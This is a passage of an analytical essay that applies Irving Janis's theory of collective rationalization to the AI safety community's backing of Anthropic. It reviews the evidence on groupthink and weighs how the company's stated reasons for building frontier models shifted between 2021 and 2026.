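# Collective rationalization and the AI safety community's support for Anthropic

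## What is collective rationalization, and how would we recognise it here?

Collective rationalization, a term from social psychology, is when the members of a group jointly produce reasons to discount a warning that might otherwise make them reconsider a decision. Yale psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in the early 1970s as one of eight symptoms of groupthink, his name for what happens when a close-knit group's drive for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of its options. Janis studied presidents, admirals and their advisers, whereas this report concerns people who work to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence, many of whom support Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

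The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, such as its deliberate use for mass harm or AI systems escaping human control. It includes grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the career advisers 80,000 Hours, nonprofit research institutes, academics, forum writers, and employees of the AI companies themselves. Many of these people came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, or through LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well. The community has no formal membership, leader or vote, so "the community backed Anthropic" means that some people gave money, others took jobs there, others recommended those jobs, and many more raised no objection.

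Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes the Claude models and is the best-known safety-focused lab, meaning a company that builds advanced AI and gives reducing AI's risks as a reason for doing so. Its case is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should work at the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given time), where they can study the dangers and push rivals toward better practice. Opponents within the same community reply that such a lab adds a competitor to the race to build advanced AI and brings dangerous systems closer. A supporter who has heard that reply may have weighed it and found it weak, or may share with colleagues a stock of answers that lets them avoid weighing it. The two cases can look much the same from outside. Janis's theory gives some help in telling them apart, though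 less than readers might expect given its fame.

### Janis's theory

After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. Janis argued in *Groupthink*, an early draft close to his 1971 *Psychology Today* article, that the failure came from how the men behaved together, not from stupidity. Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest men in American government. Janis found similar behaviour in the records of the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalations of the Korean and Vietnam wars. For contrast, he examined two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy relied on essentially the same advisers as he had for the Bay of Pigs.

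Janis's 1972 book, *Victims of Groupthink*, supplied the definition that most later writers use. People fall into groupthink when they are deeply involved in a cohesive in-group and their "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 law article). Janis distinguished groupthink from the caution of people who expect punishment for speaking up. In groupthink, members absorb the group's norms and stop thinking critically without deciding to.

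Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists the conditions that were supposed to make this likely, taken from the 1982 edition of the book. The group is cohesive. It also has structural faults: outsiders cannot easily reach it, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it does not usually work methodically, and its members share a background and an ideology. The situation is stressful, because of an outside threat or because recent failures, an overwhelming task or a moral dilemma have shaken the members' confidence.

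When groupthink takes hold, Janis expected to see eight symptoms:

- Illusion of invulnerability: members feel safe enough to take extraordinary risks and to miss clear signs of danger.
- Collective rationalization: members construct shared reasons for discounting warnings.
- Belief in the group's inherent morality: members take their own goodness for granted and overlook the ethical consequences of what they decide.
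- Stereotypes of outsiders: rivals seem too evil to negotiate with, or too weak and stupid to matter.
- Direct pressure on dissenters: anyone who questions the shared view learns that loyal members don't.
- Self-censorship: members keep their misgivings to themselves and play them down even in their own minds.
- Illusion of unanimity: members take silence for agreement.
- Self-appointed mindguards: some members shield the leader and the rest from unwelcome information.

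In Janis's account of collective rationalization, members work out reasons together for dismissing warnings and other bad news. Otherwise the bad news might make them rethink their assumptions "each time they recommit themselves to past decisions". A group must recommit to a policy from time to time, such as when the money runs out or the policy fails to deliver, and each time it has a chance to reexamine the assumptions behind the policy. Rationalization lets members recommit with those assumptions intact. Janis thought it did this by relieving anxiety, helping members believe that the risks were not so bad after all.

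His fullest example is the Vietnam War. In the autumn of 1964, before the bombing of North Vietnam began, some of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring the North Vietnamese to ask for peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if they didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough. The bombing did not bring about talks, and after each setback the group agreed that a bit more effort, such as a somewhat heavier tonnage of bombs, would prove the policy right. James Thomson, a historian who had served in the State Department and the White House, reported that the policymakers kept inventing new rationalizations so that they could "sincerely recommit themselves" to defeating the North. He was describing people who believed what they were saying. Townsend Hoopes, a senior defence official under Johnson, said that one adviser,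 Walt Rostow, had a gift for "instant rationalization": he picked out encouraging details from new reports and, where there were none, made plausible forecasts with no evidence behind them.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the American fleet there, and his staff relied on a single reason rather than a succession of excuses. They convinced themselves that Japan would never dare a full-scale surprise attack on Hawaii, because it would start a war that the United States would surely win. Nobody in the group tried to look at the matter as a Japanese leader might. Janis diagnosed the same symptom in both cases, so a shifting story is a common mark of collective rationalization but not an essential one.

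### How the theory has fared

Groupthink theory has been taught far more often than it has been tested. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies since the 1972 book, roughly one a year. Part of the difficulty is that the theory can be read in different ways. On a strict reading, groupthink requires all of the antecedent conditions, while on an additive reading it grows stronger as more of them are present. Turner and Pratkanis knew of no published evidence for either reading, and thought the studies better fitted a looser view in which the effects depend on which conditions are present together. Researchers also count the symptoms differently. Turner and Pratkanis list seven symptoms of groupthink and eight of defective decision-making, while Rose lists eight and seven.

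Case studies have supported Janis's theory of groupthink more than experiments have. Esser (1998) reviewed both in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. In the most ambitious case analysis, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) used books and articles about ten historical decisions to score each group's behaviour against a standard set of descriptions. The scores matched Janis's classification of all seven of his original cases, five as groupthink and two as careful deliberation. A statistical model of the links between the theory's parts gave it mixed support. Structural and procedural faults predicted the drive for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which predicted bad decision-making. Group cohesion and a stressful situation, the theory's more psychological conditions, predicted little.

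In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested the last step of the chain, from poor deliberation to poor outcomes. They scored 19 international crises that American presidents had handled and found that the more defects the decision process had, the worse the result for American interests and the sharper the international conflict. That is decent evidence that sloppy deliberation does harm, but it doesn't show whether groupthink caused the sloppiness.

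Researchers have seldom tested collective rationalization on its own. The closest test is a 1979 study in which Tetlock analysed the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases. Tetlock reasoned that groups that were rationalizing would discuss the issues more simplistically, and the leaders in the groupthink cases did. But leaders may also simplify for an audience. Researchers who have looked for the symptom directly have disagreed about whether it was present. In 1974 Bertram Raven studied the Watergate cover-up and found six of the eight groupthink symptoms, but not rationalization. Janis found seven, including rationalization, when he analysed the same affair for his 1982 edition. Researchers also disagreed about whether the decision to attempt the failed 1980 rescue of the American hostages in Iran was a case of groupthink at all. One analyst found all eight symptoms, while Tetlock's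 team concluded that the decision did not fit the pattern.

The theory has done badly in laboratory tests. In most of the fifteen experiments Rose describes, researchers gave groups of three to six students 20 to 40 minutes to reach a decision, then studied questionnaires and recordings. A recurring result is that groups whose leader pushes a view discuss fewer options. Results for cohesion, which Janis considered central, are mixed, and it often makes no difference. In 2000, Won-Woo Park ran the most complete test, covering all the model's variables with 64 four-person teams in a 50-minute role-play. According to Aldag's 2022 article, also called *Groupthink*, two of Park's 23 predictions held up and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Turner and Pratkanis noted that few experiments of any design have shown groupthink conditions producing worse decisions.

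These failures don't refute the theory, because it describes groups such as war cabinets, whose members are under severe stress and have worked together for years, while the experiments used students who had just met and were deciding something with no consequences. The failures don't support the theory either. After five decades the causal story remains mostly unproven, and Turner and Pratkanis even wrote that no research had supported the links Janis proposed among antecedents, symptoms and defects. That is hard to reconcile with the partial support that Esser reports from Tetlock's team, although the two reviews appeared in the same journal issue.

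*Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) summarises Robert Baron's 2005 ubiquity model as holding that the antecedent conditions are not necessary for groupthink. Rose cites Baron for the observation that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis had envisaged. If Baron is right, a community with no central decision-making group could still show it. But if a symptom appears nearly everywhere, we learn little by finding it in a particular group. Janis allowed that all in-groups may show one symptom or another from time to time without harm to the final decision, so we might expect to find some rationalizing among Anthropic's critics, or on a hospital board, as well as among its supporters.

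Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller have been the harshest critics of groupthink. Aldag restates their 1998 conclusion that the theory has lasted more because of faith, subjective perception and "retrospective sensemaking" than because of evidence. He also distinguishes several uses of the word. Some people mean only that a group put too much weight on agreement, a danger psychologists had described decades before Janis. Aldag accepts this use as long as nobody takes it as proof of the whole theory. Others apply the word to whatever group process came before a bad outcome, so every bad outcome confirms it. Janis's own standard was much stricter. In 1989 he wrote that an analyst must find that "practically all the symptoms were manifested", not just a few, along with the antecedent conditions and the resulting defects in decision-making.

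By that standard, evidence of collective rationalization among Anthropic's supporters would not establish groupthink. The claim worth testing is only that they show this one pattern of conduct, which can be described and checked whether or not Janis was right about its cause. The AI safety community has some of the conditions Janis thought lead to groupthink, such as a shared outlook and a sense of grave external threat, but it lacks others, since it has no single leader and holds many of its arguments in public. Most of these conditions are such poor predictors that not much follows from having or lacking them.

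### The trouble with hindsight

Janis chose his cases because they had gone wrong. Rose points out that analysts frequently identify groupthink only after a problem or a fiasco. This invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Someone reading the Pearl Harbor file today knows which warning was true, so Kimmel's joke that the missing Japanese carriers might be rounding Diamond Head, a headland on the same island as Pearl Harbor, seems mad. Had the carriers turned up in port the next day, nobody would remember the joke. Groups that dismissed warnings and turned out to be right rarely enter the sample.

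The case literature shows signs of this. Rose reports that every case study in his review found evidence of groupthink, although his table includes Mark Maier's 2002 study of the space shuttle Challenger disaster, which concluded that it was not a case of groupthink. When nearly every study confirms the theory, readers should be uneasy about how researchers choose their cases. Even Tetlock's team based its scores on books and articles by writers who knew how events had turned out. Clark McCauley offered one corrective in 1989 by analysing the missile crisis in two stages. In his reading, Kennedy's advisers settled on a military response quickly and in the manner of groupthink, and only afterwards deliberated carefully over what form it should take. Most accounts credit the careful deliberation because the crisis ended well.

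With Anthropic there is no agreed fiasco to work back from. This removes the strongest source of hindsight bias, but leaves the problem that a group can be susceptible to groupthink without having reasoned badly. Two earlier attempts to apply the theory to a live question illustrate this. The first, *The Black Hole Case*, looks at the scientists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, who had assessed whether their new collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. It finds CERN apparently "highly vulnerable to groupthink" based on the antecedent conditions. Neither that vulnerability nor the Earth's survival since then shows how well the scientists reasoned.

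Schippers and Rus (2021), in *Optimizing Decision-Making Processes in Times of COVID-19*, applied groupthink theory to governments in the middle of the pandemic. They could not see the governments' deliberations and worked from published evidence about the policies and their effects. They conceded that it was hard to tell whether groupthink was present while events were still unfolding. Yet they suggested that governments had framed the problem too narrowly, citing in part writers who thought the lockdowns did more harm than good. When the outcome isn't known, an analyst can end up relying on their own opinion of the policy instead. Similarly, whether people hear the reasons Anthropic's supporters give as excuses or as arguments will tend to depend on what they already think of the company.

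### From a cabinet to a community

Janis wrote about small groups whose members met. He expected the symptoms to appear outside government too, such as in business, but still where "small, cohesive groups make the decisions". The AI safety community is not such a group, which affects what can serve as evidence.

Anthropic's supporters made many separate decisions, whereas a president's inner circle has a known membership and makes one decision at a time. An investor put money in, a researcher accepted an offer, and an adviser listed the company among good places to work, each with different information and a different occasion to reconsider. There is also no single record. Janis had memoirs, official histories and the Pentagon Papers, while the evidence on the AI safety community consists of forum posts, essays, interviews and company statements. These preserve dissent better than most cabinet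 records do, but they leave out almost all private conversation. Silence is also harder to interpret, because someone who says nothing in a meeting of twelve has at least heard the question, while someone who says nothing on a forum with thousands of readers may not have seen the post.

Some writers have applied the idea to larger groups. Rose's review includes a study of the 1999 decision by American baseball umpires to strike, which suggests that groupthink can occur in such groups, and an article that draws a parallel between groupthink and academia. *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* argues that group members and group policies can reinforce each other's irrationality in large organizations just as in small groups. (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.) For example, when an organization uses euphemisms for a risky policy, members accept the policy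 more easily, and their acceptance entrenches the euphemisms. This is a philosophical argument, not an empirical finding, but it shows how a shared rationalization could spread without a meeting, through vocabulary and stock replies that people pick up from one another.

It makes sense to start with identifiable people and decisions. Parts of the community are small, cohesive groups in Janis's sense, such as a foundation's grant committee or a company's leadership, and a finding about one group should not be extended to the others. It is fair to speak of the community only if the same unexamined reason turns up across several groups, such as funders, advisers and employees. Even then, the shared reason proves little by itself, because people who have read the same good argument will also repeat the same reasons. People with the same financial interests or the same admiration for a founder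 will do so too, and those would be different explanations for the community's support.

### A four-part test

Observers can score collective rationalization in a team. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* reproduces a form for raters, who watch a medical team and mark, from 1 to 5, how far they agree with each of 14 statements. One statement describes collective efforts to explain away warnings, which it defines as picking facts and arguments after the event to justify a course already chosen. But the form needs a rater watching a team in a room, and no ready-made instrument exists for a scattered community over several years. The four conditions below were made for this case from Janis's definition and his Vietnam example, and no psychologist has validated them.

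1. Specific warnings reached supporters.
2. Supporters dismissed the warnings with shared reasons that they had not examined.
3. They did not reopen their premises at recommitment points, the occasions on which they had to decide again whether to back the lab.
4. Their reasons changed while their conclusion stayed the same.

A warning is specific if it contains a claim about the company or its strategy that could turn out true or false. General unease about AI firms doesn't count. There must also be some sign that the intended recipient received the warning, such as a reply, a citation, or a record that they were in the conversation.

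Most of the difficulty lies in judging whether a warning has been "examined". People are entitled to reject warnings, and most warnings deserve it. The signs of examination include restating the warning fairly, looking for evidence that bears on it, saying how strong the reply is, and sometimes conceding part of it. An unexamined reply tends to be one that would work equally well against any warning. "Others would build it anyway" can be used like that. It can also be true, and a supporter who has argued for it carefully, considering who the others are and how far behind they are, has examined it. It would count as collective rationalization if people used it as a stock answer and never asked whether it still holds.

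Recommitment points for a company like Anthropic might include a funding round, a job offer, the release of a more capable model, or a change in a promise the company had made. The premises are the beliefs the original support was based on. Reopening them means asking whether they are still true, which need not change anyone's mind. Supporters who do this, find their premises sound and explain why have done what Johnson's advisers avoided.

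The last condition, changing reasons, needs the most care, because honest people also change their reasons when the facts change. In the Vietnam case, Janis saw new forecasts replace failed ones, while nobody admitted that the earlier ones had been wrong or asked what their failure implied for the rest. Pearl Harbor would satisfy the other three conditions but not this one. The absence of changing reasons therefore weakens a diagnosis of collective rationalization but does not rule it out, whereas a case that fails any of the other conditions does not fit Janis's definition.

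Two earlier case studies suggest ways to reduce bias in reading such evidence. Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin studied Kent State University's decision in the 1970s to build a gymnasium beside the site where National Guardsmen had shot students. According to Esser, they required at least two examples of every symptom, used no example twice, and dropped evidence from one source if another disputed it. In their study of the Challenger disaster, Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer counted the statements in the official report that were evidence for and against groupthink, and found twice as many for it as against it. Such a count is crude, but it obliges the analyst to look for evidence against groupthink too.

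If supporters said in advance what Anthropic would have to do to lose their support, that would be considerable evidence against collective rationalization. The condition must be definite enough for an outsider to tell when it has been met. Supporters must then withdraw their support, because quietly changing the condition once it is met is evidence for collective rationalization.

Open dissent can also be evidence against collective rationalization, with a qualification from Janis. Johnson's circle tolerated doubters as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the fundamental assumptions. When Bill Moyers, one of these tame dissenters, arrived at a meeting, the President would greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A community can argue a lot about details and still never argue about its premises. Dissent therefore counts against collective rationalization when it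 challenges those premises, when well-regarded members voice it without losing their standing, and when the people it is aimed at answer it.

The clearest evidence against collective rationalization is that people act differently after a warning. For example, someone might sell a stake, turn down a job, withdraw a recommendation or attach conditions to a grant, and give the warning as the reason. Such actions are harder to fake than reflection because they involve giving something up. Unchanged conduct is weaker evidence of rationalization, because a person who examined a warning properly and judged it mistaken would also carry on as before. To distinguish rationalization from reasoned disagreement in that case, we have to look at how well the person examined the warning.

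A finding of collective rationalization would not settle whether the supporters were right. People can hold a true belief for bad reasons, and a group that reasons carefully can still back a company that does harm. The test also applies to Anthropic's critics, who have a conclusion of their own and may explain away evidence in the company's favour just as its supporters may explain away warnings. A critic meets the same four conditions if they have a ready answer to every piece of good news, never re-examine the assumption that the lab must be making matters worse, and change their objection whenever the last one fails.

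## What is the argument for a safety-focused lab at the frontier?

Anthropic's leaders have given more than one reason for building advanced AI even though they think it could cause a catastrophe. A warning about the company can undermine one reason without affecting the others, so it helps to separate them before asking whether anyone examined them. The four premises below are reconstructed from what the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said between 2021 and 2026.

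1. Inevitability: companies or governments will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people take part.
2. Research access: important safety research is possible only on frontier models.
3. Careful development: the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier than with only careless ones there.
4. Influence: a careful lab that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to raise their standards. Amodei calls this the race to the top.

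A supporter can accept some of these and not others, and the more ambitious the conclusion, the more it takes to get there.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Safety researchers should work with frontier models | Research access |
| Safety-minded people should found a new lab near the frontier | Research access, inevitability, and a belief that no existing lab will put safety first |
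| The lab should compete hard for customers | Influence, or research access combined with the high cost of frontier models |
| The lab should try to have the best models | Influence, provided that a leader has much more of it than a close follower |
| The safest lab must win | Inevitability, careful development, and a belief that whoever builds powerful AI first will dominate |

If powerful AI is coming regardless, staying out prevents nothing. This answers the objection that a safety-focused lab should not exist, but it gives nobody a reason to start one. The answer also works only if, without the lab, powerful AI would arrive just as soon and be built with no more care. A lab can be right that someone would have built powerful AI eventually and still be guilty of acceleration, by making it arrive sooner or with less care. Even a couple of years matters to anyone who thinks safety researchers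 mainly lack time.

Research access is a reason to have a safety team with good models to study, which the founders already had at OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the siblings described making a research bet inside a larger organisation and deciding that they wanted an organisation devoted entirely to it. Dario Amodei was blunter in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), saying that he and his colleagues did not feel OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers seriously.

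A lab can do safety research on a frontier model without having customers. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. The argument for selling products is that frontier models are expensive to train. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Amodei agreed that the leading models of the day had cost about $100 million, and his host expected single training runs to cost $10 billion within two or three years, an amount few donors can pay.

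The founding of Anthropic added a developer rather than replacing a careless one with a careful one, a swap nearly everyone would support. OpenAI carried on without the fourteen employees who, by TIME magazine's count, left to start Anthropic or joined it soon afterwards. The careful-development premise therefore doesn't settle whether the founding made the world safer, which depends on how the other developers responded.

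The argument also assumes that a careful lab can be careful enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to take this position because only it could justify the strategy, and that he asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that they will do the same for superintelligent ones and considers Anthropic's standard far too low.

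In its 2023 document, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The company's job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn others. Anthropic added that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A careful lab could therefore do well for years even if its strategy is a mistake.

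### Which premises could be tested?

The claim that powerful AI was inevitable is about what would have happened had the lab not been founded or supported, so observations can bear on it but cannot settle it. In 2022 Amodei could list large language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, along with others in China, South Korea and Israel. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. This is good evidence that somebody would have built powerful AI without Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about when, because Anthropic was one of those American companies and had spent the intervening years competing with the rest.

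The closest thing to a test of restraint came in 2022, when Anthropic finished the first Claude but held it back because, as TIME reported, Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and a race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had been right to wait but that it was "not totally clear-cut". One small company's restraint didn't prevent the race, but it remains unclear what would have happened if several companies had held back together or a government had made them.

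Amodei himself has treated inevitability as depending on what governments believe. He told ChinaTalk that the United States and China would race by default, but that compelling evidence of a danger to every country might change this, and that people who want a pause should first work on producing such evidence. In November 2026 he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines a prediction with a preference that would stand even if a pause were possible. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that on the night he published this, Representative Greg Casar was promoting a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. The bill's chances depend partly on whether influential people, including Amodei, say that such a law could work.

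The premise that safety research needs frontier models is easier to check, because anyone can go through the known safety methods and ask which of them depended on one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei gave the example of debate, a method he and others at OpenAI wrote about in 2018, in which two models argue and a human judges between them. Attempts to use it ran into trouble because the models could not argue coherently enough for a person to judge. He conceded that researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, though he added that strong models were helping to interpret weaker ones. A year earlier he had said that universities could do some safety research with limited access to large models, or none. So the premise is true of only some safety research. A supporter who relies on it ought to know roughly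 how much, and how far behind the frontier a lab could fall before its research suffered.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei compared Anthropic with OpenAI, calling the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment." He said that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had funded interpretability research when it had no commercial value, delayed the first Claude by about six months, and published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the development of more capable models to safeguards. These are real differences that other people can check. But the two companies hire from the same pool and compete for the same customers, so neither company's record shows what the other would have done alone. The influence premise makes the comparison harder still, because if rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, the gap between the companies closes and it becomes difficult to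 tell whether Anthropic's strategy succeeded or made no difference.

The premise that Anthropic influences its rivals leads to the most definite predictions. If it is true, rivals should adopt a practice after Anthropic does, sooner than they otherwise would have, and because of Anthropic. The order of events is on record, but motives are harder to establish. Amodei's favourite example, in the November essay, is recruitment. He asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Only the companies know whether that is true. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic have reason to mention whatever practice the company is proud of, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits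 care about.

### What the company said, and when

When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million in funding, on 28 May of that year, it said the money would pay for "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Amodei expected to focus on research for the time being. Research access was the only reason given for the lab, though Anthropic assumed its importance more than argued for it, and did not mention changing other companies. Anthropic described its next round, of $580 million, in similar terms, as a way to build large-scale infrastructure for studying the safety of computationally intensive models.

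The Future of Life Institute interview of March 2022 has the same emphasis. Amodei said that Anthropic needed large models for its safety work but "shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. Models "reasonably close to state of the art" would be enough. He also wanted the company to set a good example and encourage others to do the same. This is an early form of the influence premise, but it does not involve commercial success. Both siblings also stressed how much would depend on governments, universities and nonprofits.

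In its 2023 document on its core views, Anthropic described safety research on frontier models as "a major reason Anthropic exists". It argued that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods worked only on large models, and that proving large models were dangerous would require using them. Anthropic acknowledged that this forced "a difficult trade-off", since safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

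Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the document, titled *Anthropic*, found it unpersuasive, partly because he saw no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs or why they would pay attention to its safety work. The document addressed this only briefly. In one sentence, the company suggested that other developers might invest more in alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) if it also made models more valuable. It also promised commitments that outsiders could check. But a reader in March 2023 would have concluded that Anthropic was at the frontier mainly to study frontier models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, gave the same reason to the news site Vox that July, saying safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to run experiments on frontier models. Vox's reporter observed that a company's claim to need billions of dollars for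 safety research could seem self-serving.

Amodei relied more on the influence premise in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, also in 2023. The host asked how Anthropic could stay at the frontier once training runs cost billions, and Amodei saw three possibilities. The company could drop back and study weaker models, though he doubted it would learn enough that way. It could find a way to stay and accept the trade-offs, which he called "more positive than they appear" because of the race to the top. Here he used influence to justify trade-offs that research access alone might not have justified. Or governments or the companies themselves might decide to slow down, which he hoped for. He thought staying did more good than harm, but said there was a lot on both sides.

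By the time of TIME's interviews in May 2024, Anthropic had released Claude 3, by some measures the best model available to the public. People still cite it when they argue about whether the company speeds up the race. Amodei argued mainly that competing in the market would let Anthropic press other companies to adopt policies like the RSP, which governments might eventually turn into law. He said that Anthropic was not claiming to be better than its rivals and wanted an industry in which "everyone can be the good guy". He also briefly stated the inevitability premise, that anyone with enough money can build the technology, and maintained that finding out the dangers requires building powerful systems.

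In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down, but he still explained Anthropic's founding strategy on the grounds that AI would be built anyway and that taking part would give the company influence. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to show that a company could build carefully and make money, so that companies would compete on safety.

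In October the influence premise was used to justify more than it had been before. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to him at odds with its stated mission, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei said that much of what Calvin objected to followed from the company's long-held theory of change. He wrote that he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top were "hugely more effective" when the company was at the frontier.

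The essay Amodei published on 30 November has the fullest account of how Anthropic's influence is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talented people whom rivals then want to win back, and detailed public analyses of risk help society supervise the whole industry. Amodei also claimed outright that by operating this way, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

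### Influencing rivals and beating them

The race to the top aims to get other labs to adopt better safety practices, and it can succeed without Anthropic leading the field. If Anthropic's models slipped to third place but every other lab had adopted its safety testing, the strategy would have worked. Someone who thinks the safest lab must win would call that a failure, because another company would be about to build the most powerful system. If Anthropic were instead far ahead while its rivals cut corners to catch up, the two judgements would be reversed.

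The two aims also call for different behaviour. A lab that wants influence should give away its safety methods and can slow down as long as others follow. A lab that has to win can slow down only when it has a lead. Anthropic's conduct doesn't clearly show which aim it has. It publishes safety research, which fits the aim of influence. By its 2023 account, it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. A company trying to win would do the same, but so would one trying not to speed up the field, which is the reason Anthropic gave.

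In the November essay, Amodei denied that the race to the top is a contest to finish safe AI before anyone else finishes the unsafe kind.

He does want one side to win when the competitors are countries. He told ChinaTalk that the race to the top can work among Western companies because one law can bind them all and a company that behaves well makes it easier for regulators to go after those that don't. No such authority governs both the United States and China. He therefore wanted America to be far enough ahead, perhaps two years, that it could spend six months of its lead making its own systems safe. He favoured restrictions on selling advanced chips to China because they widen the gap without requiring anyone to go faster, though he expected that the United States would have to speed up somewhat too. In 2026 Anthropic was still making a similar argument, hoping that democracies could secure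 "a commanding lead by 2028".

If all that matters is that a democracy develops powerful AI first, however, OpenAI or Google would do just as well as Anthropic. Supporters who count America's lead in Anthropic's favour have to argue that the lead would be smaller without the company. Unless they credit its lobbying for chip restrictions, they have to argue that Anthropic has made American AI advance faster, which contradicts the claim that powerful AI would have come just as soon without it.

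### Does the lab have to lead?

In 2022 Amodei thought it was enough to be reasonably close to the state of the art, and in March 2023 the company worried about falling far behind. Both positions fit the research premise, because a model a few months old is still worth studying. Gaining influence is a stronger reason to be at the front, because recruits, customers and journalists are most interested in the best model. Rivals also find it hard to ignore a company that can say it is both the safest and the most capable.

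Calvin's list included a comment he attributed to Anthropic, made after several AI companies signed a White House safety accord in September 2026: "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this one better. A month later, in the November essay, Amodei contradicted that comment, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that isn't leading. He also admitted that being ahead accelerates the field, and called this a real tension.

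Amodei's October and November statements are compatible because they make different comparisons. In October he compared being at the frontier with being off it, and said the difference was huge. In November he compared being first with not being first, and made the difference sound modest. If both are right, a company loses most of its influence by leaving the frontier but only a little by coming second. That is a good argument for keeping up but a rather poor one for leading, given what he says leading does to the pace. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if Anthropic can race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first, it doesn't need to set the pace towards superintelligence. A defender could answer that no company can aim precisely for a close second, and that one that tries will probably end up further back. Even so, "hugely" and "less powerfully" are too vague to show how much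 acceleration the extra influence would justify.

### Learning, or a change of reasons?

Between 2021 and 2026, the main argument for Anthropic being at the frontier shifted from research to influence, but the conclusion that it should be there did not change. This pattern fits the last of the four conditions set out earlier, though honest learning can also produce it.

There is a fair case that this was learning. Setting a good example was already part of the plan in 2022, so the influence premise was not a late invention. A research group with no product had little means of influencing anyone. Once Anthropic had customers and a published safety policy, Amodei could watch how other companies reacted, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had adopted policies like the RSP within months. He also kept the old reason after adopting the new one. In September 2026 he described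 current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well.

The other reading is that the argument expanded as Anthropic's role grew. In 2022, Amodei's case was that Anthropic should stay close to the frontier for research access without racing ahead, whereas influence over the industry is a reason to lead. Yet in November 2026 Amodei wrote that the theory of change "remains the same today", and described influence over the whole industry as part of the idea that led to the founding. That may be true, since founders don't put everything they think into a funding announcement. But when he looked back at the founding on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said that he and his colleagues had thought of themselves as people who were good at scaling up models and at doing safety work on top of them. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post by Philipp Dubach, leaves this out and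 reduces the founding thesis to two claims, that powerful AI will arrive anyway and that competition on safety will push rivals to improve.

People who change their minds because they learned something can usually say whether their earlier belief held up. Amodei has come closest to doing this in a remark about another subject. In the 2022 interview, he called the models of the day a laboratory for studying the problems of future ones. In September 2026, he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because slowing down to work on the alignment of that period's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was talking about what extra time would have achieved, and a model can be worth studying even if it doesn't justify a pause. But if the comparison is apt, access to the frontier in Anthropic's first years was much less useful to safety research than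 the company's early supporters had reason to think.

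## How did the AI safety community come to support Anthropic?

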